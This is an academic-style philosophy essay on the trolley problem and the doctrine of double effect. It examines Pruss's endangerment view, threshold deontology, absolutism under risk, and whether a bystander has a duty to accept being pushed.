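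The distinction doesn't depend on pushing either. In a post from August 2023, Pruss considers a version of Thomson's loop case in which the trolley would have rolled harmlessly away along the main track if the five had not been there. He thinks turning it towards the workman is morally the same as pushing a bystander, because both agents put a person between the trolley and the five, whether by moving the person or the trolley. Thomson would have allowed the turn, but the theory should imply Pruss's verdict, because the plan succeeds only if the workman's body absorbs the impact.

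Accomplishing someone's lethal danger is not always wrong. We admire a soldier for diving on a grenade, which accomplishes his own lethal danger. Pruss thinks it would be wrong for the soldier to accomplish his own death, so he needs danger and death to differ here as well. But using an enemy civilian as a human shield is wrong. Pruss says only that such endangerment is "typically" wrong without consent, because danger is not a basic evil and there may be exceptions. The manuscript's example is a case where we can presume consent, and the 2023 post adds cases where one person has authority over another, such as an officer over a soldier.

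### Letting numbers justify the danger

The 2006 manuscript lets numbers matter through proportionality, and only for danger that an act merely causes. It doesn't say that a push becomes permissible if it saves enough people. In the October 2022 post about repeated pushes, Pruss raises the idea that numbers could also justify accomplishing someone's danger, but he offers it as a possible position and gives no separate argument for it.

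With the manuscript's account of the push, the position can explain the shift as follows:

1. It is never permissible to kill an innocent person intentionally, which includes knowingly accomplishing their death.
2. Someone who pushes the bystander accomplishes his lethal danger but not his death.
3. It is wrong to accomplish the lethal danger of someone who hasn't consented if this saves only a few people, but permissible if it saves enough.
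4. So it can be wrong to push the bystander to save five and permissible to push him to save a million.

This position needs a reason to treat killing and endangerment so differently. Pruss (2003), in *Love and Double Effect*, gives one for the absolute ban on killing. He compares a surgeon who kills a patient to save fifteen others with his organs and a police chief who cuts the power to a city block. The power cut stops a bomb that would have killed fifteen hostages, but it also turns off a man's life support. Pruss argues on explicitly Christian grounds that loving someone includes willing what is good for them, so anyone who sets out to bring about something unequivocally bad for a person acts directly against love. The surgeon does this to his patient. The police chief fails to love the man on life support in one respect, but he isn't trying to make him worse off.

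If that is what is wrong with the surgeon's act, saving more people wouldn't justify it. Adding patients gives the surgeon more people to love but doesn't change what the surgeon is trying to do to Fred. People who don't share the religious premise could accept something similar, since we can care about what others will for us as well as what happens to us. The argument also counts to some extent against the pusher, who wants a trolley to hit a man. A defender would have to say that the pusher wills only a danger, and that a danger is bad for the man because of what it may lead to. The pusher could be sincerely delighted if the man came through unhurt, whereas the surgeon, who planned to kill Fred, could not be pleased to find him still alive.

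The 2003 essay provides a little support for the claim that endangerment is different. Fred is now asleep in a lifeboat that will capsize unless someone shifts his weight to the other side. He has said that nobody is to move him, even to save his life. Pruss thinks it is clearly right to drag him across, which suggests that using a person's body against their will is not always wrong. But moving Fred saves him as well as the others. Similarly, in the Stanford entry's examples, a parent who throws a child from a burning building and a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intend to impose a risk of death, but for the sake of the person who bears it.

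The push with a 1 per cent chance of killing is better evidence. The bystander gains nothing from it and hasn't agreed to it, and the pusher accomplishes the bystander's danger just as in the fatal case. Yet it seems permissible to save five people that way. If so, the ban on accomplishing danger already has exceptions when the danger is small compared with the good it does, and it would be surprising if a larger good could never justify a greater danger. No similar argument works for killing, because death, unlike danger, doesn't come in degrees. The 1 per cent case gives the endangerment view its own reason for letting numbers count, though it doesn't show that saving a million lives justifies a danger that is certain to kill.

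Someone could block the argument by holding, as McMahan does, that exposure to a risk of harm is bad in itself and not only for what it may lead to. McMahan imagines someone who sends a rich uncle out in a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. He thinks double effect should condemn this even though the risk is one in a million. If danger were a basic evil, Pruss's principle would make it intrinsically wrong to accomplish it, and no number of lives could justify the push. But the principle would then also condemn the soldier on the grenade and the 1 per cent push. McMahan avoids such results because his version of double effect creates only a strong presumption against an act and allows consent to cancel that presumption. An absolutist about basic evils can't do that, and so has good reason not to count danger as one.

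The endangerment view has a threshold for how many lives must be saved to justify endangering someone, and people can ask why it lies where it does. But under this view, no number of lives saved would justify intentionally killing an innocent person.

### The push and the tyrant

The endangerment view and threshold deontology disagree when the death itself saves people, as they do about Foot's judge. Suppose a tyrant will execute a million people unless someone kills an innocent prisoner, and he always keeps his word. If someone kills the prisoner, one person dies and a million live, as when someone pushes a bystander to save a city.

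A threshold deontologist treats the two cases alike, so if saving a million lives justifies intentional killing on the footbridge, it also does so in the tyrant's prison.

On the endangerment view, pushing the bystander differs from shooting the prisoner because only the second plan requires a death. The city is safe even if the bystander survives the trolley, but the million die if the prisoner survives the shot. Killing the prisoner is therefore wrong whether it would save a million people or a billion. Whether it is permissible to push the bystander to save a million depends on how many lives it takes to justify endangering someone.

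| | Threshold of at most a million lives | Endangerment view |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the bystander to save a million | Permissible | Permissible, if a million is enough |
| Killing the prisoner to save a million | Permissible | Wrong |
| Torturing an innocent person to save a million | Permissible | Wrong |

The endangerment view does not relax the ban on torturing a terrorist's innocent mother, however large the bomb. Pruss gives torture and decapitation as examples of things that can cause death but are also bad in themselves. A torturer's plan depends on the victim's suffering, so the torturer accomplishes a basic evil even if the victim lives.

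The tyrant case also shows why it matters that the ban covers accomplishments and not just intentions. Suppose the tyrant demands the death of the first mammal in the prison yard, which is the prisoner. An absolutist who considered only intentions would have to allow the shooting, but would forbid it if the tyrant had asked for the death of a human being. The ban would then be almost worthless, because careful wording could get around it. On the accomplishment account, the agent may not bring about the death under either description, because the mammal's death is the prisoner's death.

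The case is harder if the tyrant only wants to see a convincing corpse. The agent may stage the prisoner's death if possible. If it isn't possible, the agent can't justify shooting the prisoner by saying that the plan only required him to look dead. Pruss makes this reply to the simple version of Bennett's bomber, arguing that someone who makes people seem dead by killing them has chosen their deaths as the means, even if a cleverer method would have spared them.

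Suppose the tyrant wants the agent to push the prisoner in front of a trolley and will release the million whether or not he survives. The plan no longer needs his death, so the endangerment view could permit the push. If the tyrant then insists on a death, the same push becomes absolutely wrong, although the trolley is just as certain to kill the prisoner as before. Some people will find it hard to believe that the terms of the bargain could matter so much. The defender answers that the terms determine whether the agent can hope that the prisoner will live. His survival would be a relief if the tyrant didn't require a death, but if he did, the agent would have to shoot the prisoner if the trolley failed to kill him.

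It isn't always clear whether an act is banned outright or wrong only as endangerment. The *Selective Outline on a PDE Paper* reports that Pruss could object to a doctor crushing a fetus's skull either because it endangers the fetus or because crushing a skull is evil in itself. In a theory where numbers can't justify endangerment, either reason could explain why the act is wrong. If numbers can justify endangerment, the choice of reason matters, because an act that is wrong only as endangerment might become permissible if enough lives depended on it.

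The same choice arises for a surgeon who takes out Fred's heart without killing him first, a variation Pruss mentions in the 2003 essay. The patients need his heart but don't need him to die. If removing it is only endangerment, the view might let surgeons harvest a healthy man's organs to save enough people, which few absolutists would accept.

A later proposal by Pruss (2020) could help here. The suggestion is to keep intention narrow and rewrite each absolute prohibition separately, so that some of its conditions concern only what the agent knows. Murder would then include intentionally arranging parts of the world in a certain way while knowing that they belong to an innocent person who can't survive that arrangement. The surgeon intends such an arrangement, with Fred's heart outside his chest, and so do the explorers who want to blow a man into small pieces. The pusher seems not to,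 because the plan doesn't require the man to end up in an arrangement he couldn't survive. It would work equally well if his body stopped the trolley and stayed in one piece.

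## Objections to the endangerment view

The endangerment view may permit pushing a man in front of a trolley to save a million people, but it never permits shooting him for the same purpose, even though the pusher can be as certain of his death as the shooter. Critics of double effect doubt that the difference between the two plans can matter so much. Even people who accept the difference may doubt that it lets the view keep both its absolute ban and its permission to push.

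### What the distinction is worth to the victim

Defenders of double effect often say that a soldier who dives on a grenade doesn't intend his own death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect reports Shelly Kagan's reply that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm to him as a means of saving the others. This is the pushing case with a grenade instead of a trolley. Someone who holds the endangerment view must say that we would be mistaken, because the person who shoved the soldier only intended his body to absorb the blast.

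Most people's judgments don't seem to depend on such a narrow idea of intention. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, asks how people might apply double effect without realising it. They might count a harm as intended whenever it is close enough to what the agent planned, or only when it helps explain what the agent did. Or they might follow Quinn's idea of direct agency and ask whether the agent involved the victim because doing so was useful. Fitzpatrick argues that Quinn's idea fits the experiments best. If so, people oppose the push because it uses the man, and shooting him to satisfy a tyrant uses him too. This makes the endangerment view less plausible as an account of what people have in mind when they change their verdict, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

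Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, argues that there is no intrinsic moral difference between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect. Nye starts with a case in which someone diverts a trolley onto one child to save five, then makes eleven changes, each meant to be as morally irrelevant as the colour of the victim's skin. By the end, a surgeon is taking one child's organs to save five. If all eleven changes are irrelevant, the push can't have a special status between diverting the trolley and taking the organs. Nye is inclined to conclude that constraints against harming people apply just as strongly to harm caused as a side effect, in which case diverting the trolley is also wrong.

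The objection is strongest from the point of view of the man on the bridge. Suppose he will die this afternoon, either pushed in front of a trolley or shot to satisfy a tyrant. It is hard to see why he should give up anything to die one way rather than the other, since he loses the rest of his life either way. Yet on the endangerment view, whether someone may kill him to save a million others depends on how he would die. He might reply that he cares about not being wronged and that only the shooting would wrong him, but this assumes the moral difference we were trying to explain.

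Quinn's (1989) answer, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, is that harming someone by using them presumes they are available for the agent's purposes, which is offensive in a way that the harm alone is not. This gives the man a reason to mind being pushed more than being hit by a diverted trolley. But it doesn't help the endangerment view distinguish the push from the shooting, because both treat him as available.

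In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that killing and endangering are different kinds of act. On this account, deontological rules apply to intentional acts, and changing the risk can change what kind of act someone performs. Seriously endangering a person may be disrespectful even though we don't owe everyone a guarantee of safety. The boundary between killing and endangering can be vague, as many boundaries between kinds are. The account gives a good reason not to treat a push with a 1 per cent chance of killing as a hundredth of a killing. But because it separates acts by their risk, it doesn't distinguish a push that is certain to kill from an equally risky shooting.

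A better reply is that the two plans commit the agent to different things. If the victim survives, someone who needs him dead has to try again, whereas the pusher can call an ambulance. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* similarly argues that people have a closer relation to the effects they intend than to those they merely foresee. The victim can care about this too, since most of us would mind if someone's plans required our death, even if we were going to die anyway.

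This reply shows that the difference is real, but not that it is large enough to support an absolute ban. When death is certain, the man on the bridge gains nothing from the pusher's willingness to call an ambulance. An absolutist therefore has to deny that the ban's strength depends on how much it matters to the victim. They have to say that some ways of treating a person are ruled out whatever the victim thinks of the alternatives.

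### The surgeon who only wants the organs

Nonconsequentialists often argue that it is sometimes wrong to do what produces the greatest good by citing what Kamm (2024) calls the Transplant Case, in which a doctor could kill one healthy person for organs that would save five. Nye cites figures from John Mikhail in which 92 per cent of a diverse group said the transplant was wrong, while 90 per cent said it was permissible to divert the trolley.

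The surgeon could offer the same defence as the pusher, since the five patients need organs but do not need anyone to die. The endangerment view can still condemn the operation, because the surgeon puts someone in lethal danger without that person's consent, and saving five people is not enough to justify that.

The difficulty comes when the number of people saved is larger. If saving a thousand people is enough to justify pushing a man off a bridge, it also seems enough to justify cutting out a patient's heart when its tissue would cure a thousand people. Some people would accept both, but anyone attracted to an absolute ban on killing probably hoped it would protect patients from surgeons.

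The case also raises doubts about the view's reason for condemning the operation when only five people need organs. According to Koons and O'Brien, the Catholic philosophers Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez agreed with traditional morality that a certain class of abortions was unjust, but held that these abortions were wrong because the deaths they caused were a disproportionate harm, not because they were intentional killings of the innocent. The endangerment view would similarly condemn the surgeon's operation because too few people benefit, whereas most people would say that the surgeon murdered a patient for his organs.

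One reply is that removing someone's heart is evil in itself, as Pruss thinks torture and decapitation are. But a surgeon may remove a healthy kidney from a willing donor, or amputate a leg to save a life, so removing part of a person can't always be evil in itself. A defender of this reply would have to say that it is evil in itself only when the person can't live without the part. The obvious reason for drawing the line there is that the removal causes death, but that would make it bad because of its result, not in itself.

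Pruss mentions Mark Murphy's suggestion that some apparent problems for double effect are really about justice and authority. Nobody except the patient has the authority to give away his heart, which plausibly explains why the surgeon acts wrongly. But nobody has the authority to use the man on the bridge as a brake either. If saving a thousand people can override his authority over his body, it is unclear why it can't override the patient's.

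The most promising reply is the rule from Pruss's 2020 proposal that it is murder to arrange parts of the world in a way that one knows an innocent person can't survive. Under this rule, the surgeon commits murder and the pusher does not, but that result depends on a fine distinction between arrangements and events.

The pusher's plan requires a collision that the pusher knows the man can't survive. If the rule also covered events that a victim can't survive, the push would be murder and no number of people saved could justify it. A defender could say that a man without a heart is already in a fatal condition, whereas a collision only leads to one. This may satisfy someone who already thinks the two acts are very different, but others will suspect that the rule is limited to arrangements only so that it applies to the surgeon and not to the pusher.

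### How many people are enough?

Pruss suggests that lethal endangerment "becomes permissible once the number of people saved is high enough", but doesn't say what that number is. If it is 500, a critic can ask why saving 499 isn't enough. Critics ask threshold deontologists the same kind of question.

The natural reply is that proportionality is a matter of degree everywhere in ethics. A manufacturer may sell a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects, as long as the benefit to public health is large enough. Nobody can say exactly how many deaths would make this wrong, and we don't conclude that vaccination is always permissible or never permissible. Peter Cataldo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites, says that the Catholic tradition assesses proportionality along five dimensions:

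- how bad the effect is
- how much it depends on the act
- how closely it follows
- how certain it is
- how strong the obligation is to prevent it

None of these comes with a number, so an exact cut-off would be surprising.

A threshold deontologist can say the same about killing. Our inability to name the number is no more an objection to a threshold for murder than it is to the vaccine. The reply therefore shows at most that the endangerment view is no more arbitrary than its rival.

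The endangerment view may do better against Ellis's complaint that the ban on murder, unlike a speed limit, has no aim that we can compare with saving lives. A rule against endangering people does exist to protect lives, so we can compare the danger to the bystander with the danger to the people on the track without weighing the ban on murder itself.

If protecting lives were the only purpose of the rule, saving five would be enough to justify the push, as it is to justify turning the trolley. The view therefore needs a further reason against putting someone in danger as part of a plan, one strong enough to outweigh saving five. Cataldo's dimensions don't provide it, since the workman on the side track is as certain to die as the bystander and the trolley hits him just as directly. That leaves the objection to using the bystander without his consent, but it is no easier to say how many lives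 would outweigh that objection than to say how many would justify a killing.

A defender can reply that uncertainty about the cut-off doesn't affect the absolute ban on intentional killing, because the cut-off belongs to a separate rule about danger. That is true, but the ban doesn't protect the man on the bridge from the push. The number saved still determines whether someone may do something that is certain to kill him.

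### The catastrophes that the ban still allows

The usual complaint against absolutism, as Cook describes it, is that it forbids violating a constraint even when that is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The endangerment view avoids this in some cases, since it can permit a push that would save a city. But if a tyrant will kill a million people unless someone kills an innocent prisoner, the view still forbids killing the prisoner. Anyone who gave up absolutism because it would require letting a million people die will object to the endangerment view for the same reason.

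The absolutist can point out that the tyrant would be responsible for the deaths. Someone who refuses to kill on his orders hasn't chosen that a million people should die, and giving in may encourage him to make more demands. This explains some of our reluctance, but not an absolute ban. In another case, the bomber is dead but has left a device attached to an innocent man's chest that will destroy a city unless the man's heart stays still for an hour. No one is left to make demands or be encouraged, but the city is still in danger.

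The case also shows that anyone who adopts the rule about arrangements to protect patients from surgeons has to let the city be destroyed. On the narrowest understanding of intention, the plan requires only that the man's heart stop, not that he die, since a machine could in principle keep him alive. If there is no machine, stopping his heart might count as endangerment, which saving a city could justify. But under the rule, it is murder, because an innocent man can't survive an hour with his heart stopped and nothing to do its work.

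A more direct answer is that the ban on killing was never meant to limit the number of deaths. If killing is wrong because of what the killer is trying to do to the victim, as Pruss holds, the number of people who benefit doesn't change that. An absolutist can agree that a million deaths are a million times as bad as one, and that anyone who could save a million people by permissible means must do so, and still think that sometimes no permissible way exists.

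Threshold deontologists also have to accept some preventable deaths. If it takes a thousand lives to justify a killing, they must let 999 people die rather than kill one. They can reply that their theory limits how many people must be left to die, whereas absolutism sets no limit. Absolutists can answer that a person's protection from being killed for the benefit of others would mean less if it depended on how many others there were.

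Philosophers disagree about how unusual absolutism is. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch wrote in 2008 that hardly any contemporary deontologist is an absolutist, at least among secular ones, but Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks Huemer has produced a credible list of counterexamples. The endangerment view makes absolutism easier to accept for someone who already finds it believable, because it removes one kind of catastrophe. It offers much less to someone who rejects absolutism because of catastrophes in general.

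### When nobody knows whether the victim is innocent

A ban on killing the innocent also has to apply when an agent doesn't know whether a killing would violate it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that no absolute ban can handle such cases satisfactorily. Banning every act with any chance of being the forbidden kind would rule out almost everything we do, while banning only acts certain to be of that kind would rule out almost nothing, because we are hardly ever completely certain. The remaining option is to choose a probability, such as 10 per cent, above which no benefit can justify the act.

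Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already devised a case against this kind of cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the case. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a sniper shoots that skier dead. The sniper believes that we ought to kill people who are deliberately attacking others, but that we must never kill someone who threatens others by accident. The sniper can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

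Suppose that each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, that the two chances are independent, and that the cut-off is 10 per cent. The sniper may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent. We could try to avoid this result by assessing each shot separately. Then it would be permissible to shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits both, which is hard to believe.

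Huemer relies on the principle that an agent may perform two acts if each would be permissible whether or not the agent also performed the other. The principle doesn't apply to a bomb that someone can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if they cut both, because cutting the red wire is permissible only if they leave the blue one alone. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier doesn't affect what happens when the sniper shoots the other.

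A defender of the cut-off could say that the first shot uses up most of the sniper's permitted risk and so makes the second shot wrong. Huemer replies with an example about criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish someone who has more than a 10 per cent chance of being innocent, and a country convicts people only if their chance of innocence is below one in ten thousand. After a million convictions, the country would still almost certainly have punished an innocent person. If the 10 per cent limit applied to all its convictions together, the country could hardly have a criminal justice system.

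Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest limiting the risk to each person instead. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 6 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more people than it killed. The table shows how each would affect innocent people, and whether a 10 per cent limit on the risk to each person rules it out.

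| | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent deaths on average | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | About 0.1 | Yes |
| Bombing 500 people who are either all combatants or all innocent | 10% | 50 | No |
| Destroying one of ten cities of a million people, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | No |

Under the limit, the soldier would have to destroy a city at random rather than take a slightly greater risk of wrongly killing one man. This objection is decisive if the limit is the only thing that matters. Someone could add a rule about the total number of deaths, but they would then have to explain, for that rule too, when a small chance of violating a ban is acceptable.

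### How far the problem affects the endangerment view

The endangerment view avoids part of this difficulty. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, but nobody's death is part of the plan, so the absolute ban doesn't apply and the driver only has to weigh the danger. The ban may not apply even to the sniper, since a bullet that stopped a skier without killing him would work just as well.

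Huemer considers a similar defence, based on double effect, that we can know our own intentions even when we can't predict the results of our acts. He doubts that we can be certain even of our intentions, but his main objection is that an agent may intend to kill a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. To apply this to the endangerment view, suppose that each skier carries a device that will trigger the avalanche unless he dies. The sniper's plan then requires both skiers to die, and either may be innocent.

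Pruss's emphasis on what agents accomplish makes the problem more common. Suppose someone puts down poison to kill a noisy animal behind a wall. Their plan requires its death. If there is a one in a billion chance that the noise comes from a person, there is the same chance that the plan's success will be an innocent person's death. Being sure of one's intentions doesn't solve the problem, because the ban depends on what is actually behind the wall. Defenders of the view must either reject pest control or explain why tiny chances don't count.

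In another post, Pruss offers an explanation. He imagines someone who thinks it would be wrong to violate a constraint even to save a million lives, and who can save ten thousand people by doing something that has a 1 per cent chance of violating that constraint. If we represent the constraint by treating a violation as worse than a million deaths, a 1 per cent chance of violation is worse than ten thousand deaths. The person would then have to let the ten thousand die to avoid that 1 per cent chance, which Pruss finds very implausible.

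He suggests that constraints exist because certain acts set the agent's will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life. Someone who is very likely to be killing an innocent person sets their will against that life, but someone who takes a small risk of doing so does not. This fits his view of why killing is wrong and explains why a ban can be absolute without covering every tiny risk. The pest controller is still trying to get rid of a rat, despite the slight possibility of a terrible mistake.

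The endangerment view is less helpful when the chance that a target is innocent is neither large nor small. If the chance is 30 per cent, it isn't clear whether someone who shoots the target has set their will against an innocent life. Pruss could say that the boundary here is vague, as Tenenbaum says of the boundary between endangering people and imposing trivial risks on them. But the skiers would still be a problem near the boundary, where each shot might be acceptable alone but not both together. Pruss could reply that shooting a second skier doesn't change the sniper's attitude to the first, so two acceptable shots remain acceptable together. That seems right for two skiers, but it becomes harder to defend as the number of targets rises and the agent becomes certain that some of them are innocent.

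Other replies give the risk an exact weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty describes proposals by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach and by D. Black that put an upper limit on how much good an act can do. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person has a value of minus 1,000. Nobody may then knowingly kill an innocent person, but a large enough rescue can justify any chance below 10 per cent of killing one.

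The upper limit is a problem when someone faces several risks at once. Suppose saving ten people is worth 70 units and saving twenty is worth 85, while a 6 per cent risk of killing an innocent skier counts for 60 units against shooting. Shooting one skier to save ten people is then justified. Shooting a second skier to save ten more adds only 15 units of benefit, with another 60 against. The sniper should therefore shoot one skier and let the second group of ten die, although the two groups are in the same position. Lee-Stronach has also proposed ignoring very small probabilities, an approach Barrington (2022) also examines in *Deontological Decision Theory*. That would help with the rat, but not with the skiers, whose chances of being innocent are too large to ignore.

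Threshold deontologists find all of this easier. If they hold, for example, that killing an innocent person is justified only when it saves a thousand, they can say that a 1 per cent risk of killing one needs only a hundredth as much justification. Huemer proposes this treatment for any reason with a finite weight. A sniper facing two skiers then adds up the risks and the people saved. Huemer thinks it is unclear what evidence could favour absolutism over this moderate view. A high enough threshold can match most people's verdicts even about cases like the surgeon and the prisoner, which an absolutist would cite as evidence.

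### From a thousand small risks to ten certain deaths

Tarsney thinks absolutists can do better than their critics allow. His defence of a cut-off begins with someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house and who would rather go to a football game. If keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun, there are four possible results, from worst to best:

1. going to the game and breaking a promise
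2. painting when there was no promise
3. going to the game when there was no promise
4. painting and keeping a promise

If the chance that there was a promise is at least a half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach or exceed each level on this scale, and more likely for some levels. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and Tarsney argues that it is never rational to choose a dominated option. Painting no longer dominates below a half, so the cut-off isn't arbitrary, though Tarsney admits that a half is far too high for punishing the innocent. He regards the rule against dominated options as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

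For the skiers, Tarsney proposes that each choice should pass the test separately, and that hitting both with one bullet still involves two choices. This works as long as the sniper could have shot just one of them instead. If the only possible shot hits both, the sniper faces a single choice and may have to let all twenty people die. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks absolutists can't avoid results of this kind.

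He explains why with a series of cases. In the first, someone takes a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, which seems permissible. If so, a thousand people may each do the same, and one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime. That person may then do it a thousand times at once, perhaps by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that has the same effect. It shouldn't matter if only the master button is left. Nor should it matter if the risks become linked, so that the button is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, or if the agent learns their names. The agent would then be killing ten people known to be innocent in order to save ten thousand.

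Pruss's case of repeated pushes has the same structure as Tarsney's buttons, but the endangerment view could accept the conclusion in Pruss's case, since the last push is no more an intentional killing than the first. The conclusion is a bigger problem for the view in Tarsney's case, because the buttons kill people who may be innocent. Tarsney would resist the argument at the point where the separate buttons disappear, which makes the verdict depend on how many choices the agent has.

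The endangerment view allows a different reply, because it matters how each death helps. Suppose that 990 of the thousand targets are attackers who each threaten ten people, and that the other ten are harmless people whom the master button can't spare. Killing those ten contributes nothing to the rescue, so their deaths are a side effect of saving 9,900 people. Proportionality can permit killing them even if the agent knows their names, and doing so doesn't violate an absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent.

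The reply fails if the ten are like Smith and Jackson's innocent skiers, each carrying a device that only his death will switch off, and the agent presses the button partly to save the people they threaten. The plan then requires ten innocent deaths. The absolutist has to say that pressing became wrong at some point between the first 1 per cent risk and the list of names. If Pruss is right about the will, the most natural point is when the agent becomes certain that the button will kill ten innocent people. But with a thousand independent risks, the chance of killing at least one innocent person was already about 99.996 per cent, and the average number of innocent deaths was also ten.

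## Whether the bystander has a duty to accept the push

The endangerment view lets someone push a man into a trolley's path if this saves enough people, but it doesn't explain why a hundred or a thousand would be enough. The owed-sacrifice view offers an explanation, which is that by then the man has a duty to accept the danger. The argument goes like this:

1. A person may have no duty to die for five strangers but have a duty to die for a hundred.
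2. If someone ought to accept a lethal danger, it can be permissible to put them in it without their consent.
3. So it can be wrong to push a bystander to save five people and permissible to push him to save a hundred.

The second premise gives a duty to consent the same effect as consent. Cases involving volunteers make it plausible. Suppose the man on the bridge wants to give his life for the five but can't climb over the railing. Pruss thinks someone may push him, just as someone may push a willing soldier onto a grenade that the soldier can't reach. For an absolutist like Pruss, this reasoning works only if the push endangers the man without being an intentional killing, because a victim's consent doesn't make it permissible to kill an innocent person intentionally.

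### Reordering people in a tunnel

In August 2023, Pruss compared the push with a case he calls Reorder Push. A trolley is coming down a tunnel too narrow for anyone to step aside. Five small people are on the track, with a large person behind them. If nobody acts, the trolley will kill the five, and their bodies will stop it before it reaches the large person. Moving the large person to the front would save the five and kill the large one.

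Pruss thinks this move is permissible, even though one person's body stops the trolley and five people live, as on the footbridge. The trolley is heading for all six, and the large person is safe only because the others happen to be in the way. Pruss also imagines the six standing side by side across the track, where the trolley will kill them all. It would be reasonable for the five to step behind the large person, but "utterly unreasonable" for the large person to step behind the five.

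He concludes that the large person ought, in justice, to refuse a protection that would leave five people to die, and that others may therefore move them without their consent. He doesn't think a duty to consent always has this effect. In sexual cases, for example, the difference between consenting and having a duty to consent matters a great deal. Endangerment may be different because authority can sometimes replace consent to being endangered. An officer may be allowed to push an unwilling soldier onto a grenade, but nobody's authority could make sex without consent permissible.

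The man on the footbridge does the five no obvious injustice by staying where he is, because he would be just as safe if they weren't there. If he has a duty to die for them, it is probably a duty of charity. Other people have a right to what we owe them in justice, such as the repayment of a loan. A duty of charity, such as giving to famine relief, can be just as real even though no particular person has a right to the money.

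Pruss leaves open whether a duty of charity is enough to permit the push. The table shows what follows from each answer, assuming that people have a duty to die for a hundred strangers but not for five.

| | The person's duty | If either kind of duty is enough | If only justice is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the large person to the front to save five | Justice | Permissible | Permissible |
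| Pushing a bystander to save five | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pushing a bystander to save a hundred | Charity | Permissible | Wrong |

The tunnel case is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why numbers matter on the footbridge, because the large person already has the duty when only five lives are at stake. The owed-sacrifice view can explain the shift only if people have a duty of charity to die for strangers and others can enforce it.

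### Must anyone die for strangers?

In a post from July 2023, Pruss was fairly confident that nobody has to die to save one stranger, and unsure about two. He thought that the sacrifice becomes obligatory once it would save enough people. Vallentyne's *On the Duty of Altruism* discusses a similar question from Steven Cahn, whether you must give your life if that is the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city. Vallentyne notes that promises, contracts and past wrongs can create special duties to do so. The man on the bridge has promised nothing and wronged nobody, so any duty to accept the push would have to come from the number of people he could save.

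Morality seems to let each of us give extra weight to our own life, which would explain why we don't have to die to save five strangers. One argument for a duty to accept the push is that this weight is limited. If someone may count their own life as equal to at most fifty strangers' lives, for example, they may not refuse to die to save fifty-one. Another argument appeals to risk. Most people would think badly of someone who refused to take a 1 per cent risk of death to save five strangers. If certain death is only a hundred times as much to ask, the same person should be willing to die to save five hundred. A duty to accept small risks would also explain why a single push with a 1 per cent chance of killing the bystander seems permissible.

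Neither argument will persuade someone who thinks our lives are our own and nobody ever has to give theirs up. But it is hard to believe that a person who let a million people die to save himself did nothing wrong, however easily we might forgive him.

Survey evidence is unsettled even when the number saved is five. Di Nucci's *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* describes a study by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser in which someone called Jesse could turn a trolley away from five people and onto either another person or himself. Thirty-eight per cent of participants said Jesse should turn it onto himself. Di Nucci put a version of the question to a different group, with "you" in place of "Jesse". Of the 74 people who answered that version first, only 11 chose to die. People can also think Jesse should sacrifice himself without thinking he has a duty to.

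### Enforcing a duty to suffer harm

The second premise has a precedent in Victor Tadros's *The Ends of Harm* (2011). Tadros thinks it is normally wrong to harm one person as a means of benefiting others, which we seem to do when we punish a criminal to deter other people. He argues that punishment is an exception because offenders already have a duty to protect potential victims, and punishing them enforces that duty.

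Pomona College's *Punishment and duties* (2014), a set of course notes, quotes an example from Tadros. Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, and both hit men arrive at once. From where he stands, Wayne can block each hit man's bullets only with the body of the person who hired the other one. He pulls Evelyn and Fred into the line of fire, and both die. Tadros starts from the idea that each has a duty to protect Wayne from the killer they hired, even by taking the bullet. Wayne could enforce those duties directly if the positions were different. Tadros thinks he may also enforce them by swapping the two, so that each dies stopping the threat the other created.

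Jonathan Quong makes a similar exception in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). In the formulation quoted in *The Scope of the Means Principle*, harming someone by using their body is wrong unless they have consented or are "duty bound to suffer this harm". According to *Innocence Lost*, it is a general point about moral theory that an enforceable duty to undergo something would explain why others may impose it.

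All of this supports the second premise only for enforceable duties. Fred and Evelyn have such duties because they tried to have Wayne killed. The Pomona notes add that it would have been wrong for Wayne to grab an innocent person, Stephen, to block the bullets. The man on the bridge is in Stephen's position. A defender of the owed-sacrifice view can say that Stephen has no duty to die for one person but would have one if Wayne's death meant the deaths of a million others. That may be right, but Tadros's example doesn't show it.

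Some duties to help others with our bodies don't seem enforceable. Even if a healthy person ought to give a kidney to a stranger who will die without one, hardly anyone would conclude that a surgeon may take it by force. Perhaps this is only because a single life is at stake, or because surgeons lack an authority that a government might have. But the person deciding whether to push has no more authority over the bystander than the surgeon has over the donor.

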